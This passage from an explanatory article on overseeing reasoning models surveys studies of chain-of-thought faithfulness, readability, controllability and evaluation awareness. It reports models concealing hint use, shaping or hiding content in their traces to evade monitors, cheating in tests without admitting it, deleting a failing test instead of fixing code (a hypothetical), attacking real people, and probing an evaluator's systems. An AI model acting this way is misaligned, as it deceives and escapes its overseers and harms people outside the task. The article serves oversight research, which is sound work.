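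These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model may recall a trick that the student would have to discover, so the result doesn't mean that Astra can hold 40 minutes' worth of human planning in its hidden states. When it can write, the same model reportedly finishes software tasks that take a person a working week, or about 60 times as long. The two kinds of task are too different for that ratio to mean much, but the gap is wide enough that long projects almost certainly still require writing.

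Reading the reasoning offers less protection than it seems to, because a model that has to write down a hard plan can still leave out a single bad decision within it. An agent repairing a program may need thousands of words to find the fault, yet decide without writing anything to delete the failing test instead of fixing the code.

A change of architecture could leave no written reasoning to read. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text.

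### Whether people can follow it

R1-Zero switched languages while reasoning, which showed that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce readable text. A trace that looks ordinary but carries hidden reasoning would be worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of that.

Readable text can still be hard to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people, whom they recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and laid out its reasoning in six formats. The researchers planted one error in some of the traces and asked people to find the faulty step. The table shows four of the formats:

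| Format | Found the faulty step (%) | Saw an error in a correct trace (%) | Preferred this format overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |

People liked the plan-first format best but were much worse at finding errors in it. Suppose a reader checks 100 traces, 10 of which contain an error. At these rates, a reader of plain traces would find nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 7 correct ones. With the plan-first format, the same reader would find about 6 and wrongly flag about 17, so about three in four flagged traces would contain no error.

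The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. Two mistakes out of 26 make 7.7%, and five out of 26 make 19.2%, so the difference could be due to just three people. The gap in finding errors is harder to dismiss, but structure itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since people did well with the series of smaller problems. The planted errors may also have been subtler in some formats than in others, a limitation Lim and colleagues acknowledge.

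The traces in the study averaged about four steps, while R1's run to thousands of tokens. GPT-5 also arranged the study's traces as the prompt instructed. Still, many users see only a tidied version of a model's reasoning, such as Gemini's summaries. If a neat layout makes errors harder to find in a four-step trace, it is unlikely to make them easier to find in a summary of four hundred steps.

### Hints that go unmentioned

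*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested faithfulness by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1's in 39%.

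METR and others replied that these hints were too easy to be a fair test of monitoring. A model needs no reasoning to pick the letter that a hint points to, so it can do that without writing anything. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the traces nearly always showed the work.

The reply is a good defence of monitoring for long plans, but it also accepts that small influences can go unrecorded. These matter in planning because a hint may determine which supplier an agent contacts first or which of two valid plans it prefers.

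How often a model admits to using a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested R1 and a range of newer models with five kinds, and used a Claude Sonnet model to judge the traces. When a hint had influenced R1, the model admitted it only 31% of the time if the hint played on consistency, but 88% of the time for the kind it admitted most often. Across all the models, the highest rates were roughly 73%, for hints about the grader and hints involving unethical information. An overseer reading the traces is therefore more likely to catch open rule-breaking than subtle bias.

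R1 averaged 67% over the five kinds, far above the 39% Anthropic measured for it. The studies used different hints and judged the traces differently, so both figures depend partly on the method. Newer models are not reliably better. The averages ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Reasoning training seems to have helped at first. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary chat models. The paper suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may be the reason, but this is a hypothesis because most developers had not published how they trained their models.

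### Traces altered midway

If the trace guides the model, changing it should change what the model does next. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine open models, several of them distilled from R1. They used 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that the models could already solve. They cut each trace at one of five points, altered it, and had the model continue from there eight times.

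Some alterations were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or misleading content, such as a false mathematical statement. Most models recovered almost every time, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The weakest model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

The models reacted to the insertion before recovering. Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of an ordinary trace, became much more frequent immediately after most alterations, and returned to their normal frequency within about five sentences. In one case, inserted text about slavery and the American Constitution interrupted a 14-billion-parameter model's trace while it was solving a puzzle about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and resumed solving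 it.

This means that one wrong or alarming line in a trace is poor evidence of a wrong answer, because the model may recover from it. It also suggests that correcting a plan by editing the trace may not work, since a model that discards inserted errors might discard inserted corrections too. The experiment didn't test that possibility, or problems at the edge of the models' ability, where recovery is probably harder.

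Having another model paraphrase the trace up to the cut did the most consistent damage of any alteration, even though it kept the meaning intact. The share of sentences expressing doubt afterwards fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became 22 to 62% shorter. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of useful doubt, because the paraphrase removed the hedges and the model continued in the same confident style. This explanation fits the other two models less well, as their traces became more than three times as long.

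A further test partly supports the explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration improved recovery on the logic problems, usually by 3 percentage points or less, but by about 20 when the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning was inserted early. This partly answers the complaint that models write "wait" only because people do, since the word affects what the model does next regardless of where the habit came from.

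But recovery depended less on the content of the trace than on the model that continued it. The researchers had a weak model, with 1.5 billion parameters, continue altered traces after QwQ-32B had written the first third. The weak model recovered in 67% of cases, compared with 65% when it continued its own traces. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued the weak model's traces.

### Training and control over the trace

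R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on the content of its reasoning, so training did not teach it to make that text look acceptable. If a developer penalises suspicious traces, the model can earn its reward by cleaning up the text while behaving as before, and the monitor loses the evidence it relies on.

Developers may still have good reasons to train on the trace. Process supervision, which rewards sound reasoning steps, could make models safer but may require such training. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, accepts that this might turn out to be the right choice even if it makes traces less informative. OpenAI has committed not to apply such training pressure directly to the traces of its leading models.

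A related danger is that a model could shape its trace at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports tests of this on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or end every sentence with a given word. Thirteen reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their traces often included remarks that they were failing to comply, but the failures continued.

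Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, control fell more than tenfold during training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had unusually high control, and later Claude models had less. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a forum post about the same research, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's control may have been high because its training had put pressure on its trace. If so, the 25% in the hint experiments may also partly reflect how Anthropic trained that model.

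Obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI presented the tests as an early warning rather than a measure of deception. The warning came within six months. According to the trade publication Forkast, the same kind of control rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, with traces of matched length, so the March study's reassuring title no longer describes OpenAI's own models. Some newer models are also better at evading monitors that read their reasoning.

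UK AISI found a similar trend when it told models to leave specified content out of their traces. Newer models did this better than older ones but still had trouble doing it over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports. This is somewhat reassuring for overseeing long plans, which need long traces. UK AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

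TNW (2026) reported in September that signatories of the 2025 position paper, which proposed reading traces, disagreed publicly about how bad the news about GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

### Models that suspect a test

Developers also read traces during safety tests before releasing a model. These tests are a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In 96% of cases in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct.

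Suppose that 1,000 test runs contain no misconduct. A common rule of thumb then puts the true rate of misconduct below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/40, or 7.5%. The developer would need 25 times as many runs to support the 0.3% bound for a model that doesn't suspect a test.

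That calculation is the pessimistic case, because it treats the other 960 runs as worthless. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it might act the same way whether or not it expects to be graded. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". If a model had it, its suspicions would not make the test results less reliable.

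There is evidence that Mythos 5.2 does not fully have it. Anthropic's audits used interpretability tools to look for awareness of testing inside the model, and linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much, so nobody outside the company can correct the test results for it.

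A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation does not always improve its behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

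This is a problem for anyone who reads the trace as an explanation. The model's direct answers suggest that it could have avoided what looks like a mistaken belief, "These people are simulated." Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its trace. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because the behaviour may be a response to the test.

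Evaluators can at least see a model's suspicion that it is being tested when it appears in the trace. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网科技. If a later model still detected tests but stopped writing such remarks, its results would look cleaner but be no more informative.

### What an overseer can check without the trace

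An overseer who distrusts every word of the trace can still check the plan, the actions and the resulting state.

If the agent submits its plan before acting and the rules are written down, a verifier can check the plan regardless of why the model chose it. But if the goal *G* doesn't mention a tower that somebody wanted to keep, a plan that puts A on B passes even if it knocks that tower down.

The overseer can deal with this by listing a set *P* of facts that must stay true throughout the plan. If the plan passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the verifier checks that *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ, as before, and also that *P* ⊆ *s*ᵢ for every *i*. In the trip example, *P* could include "the total is at most €900" and "the passport details have gone only to the airline". It is hard to think of everything that belongs in *P*.

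An agent can write a valid plan and then not follow it, so the overseer also needs a record of the agent's actions, kept by the environment rather than the agent. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models that had cheated in its tests often did not mention it in their traces or admit it when asked. A configuration error had made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and caused no damage.

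Finally, the overseer has to check the state of the world after the plan is carried out. When GPT-5-mini gave a classical planner the wrong length for a Sokoban corridor, checking the resulting plan against that incorrect description would not have revealed the error. The overseer could find it only by checking directly where the box ended up, rather than accepting the agent's report that it had finished.

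The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether watching actions is enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious ones. A series of actions can look harmless until the last one, and their purpose may appear earlier only in the trace. This may partly explain why monitors with access to the trace did better in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Checking the final state comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a payment or deleting an archive. For those actions, the overseer can make the agent wait until the plan has passed its checks and a person has approved the step.
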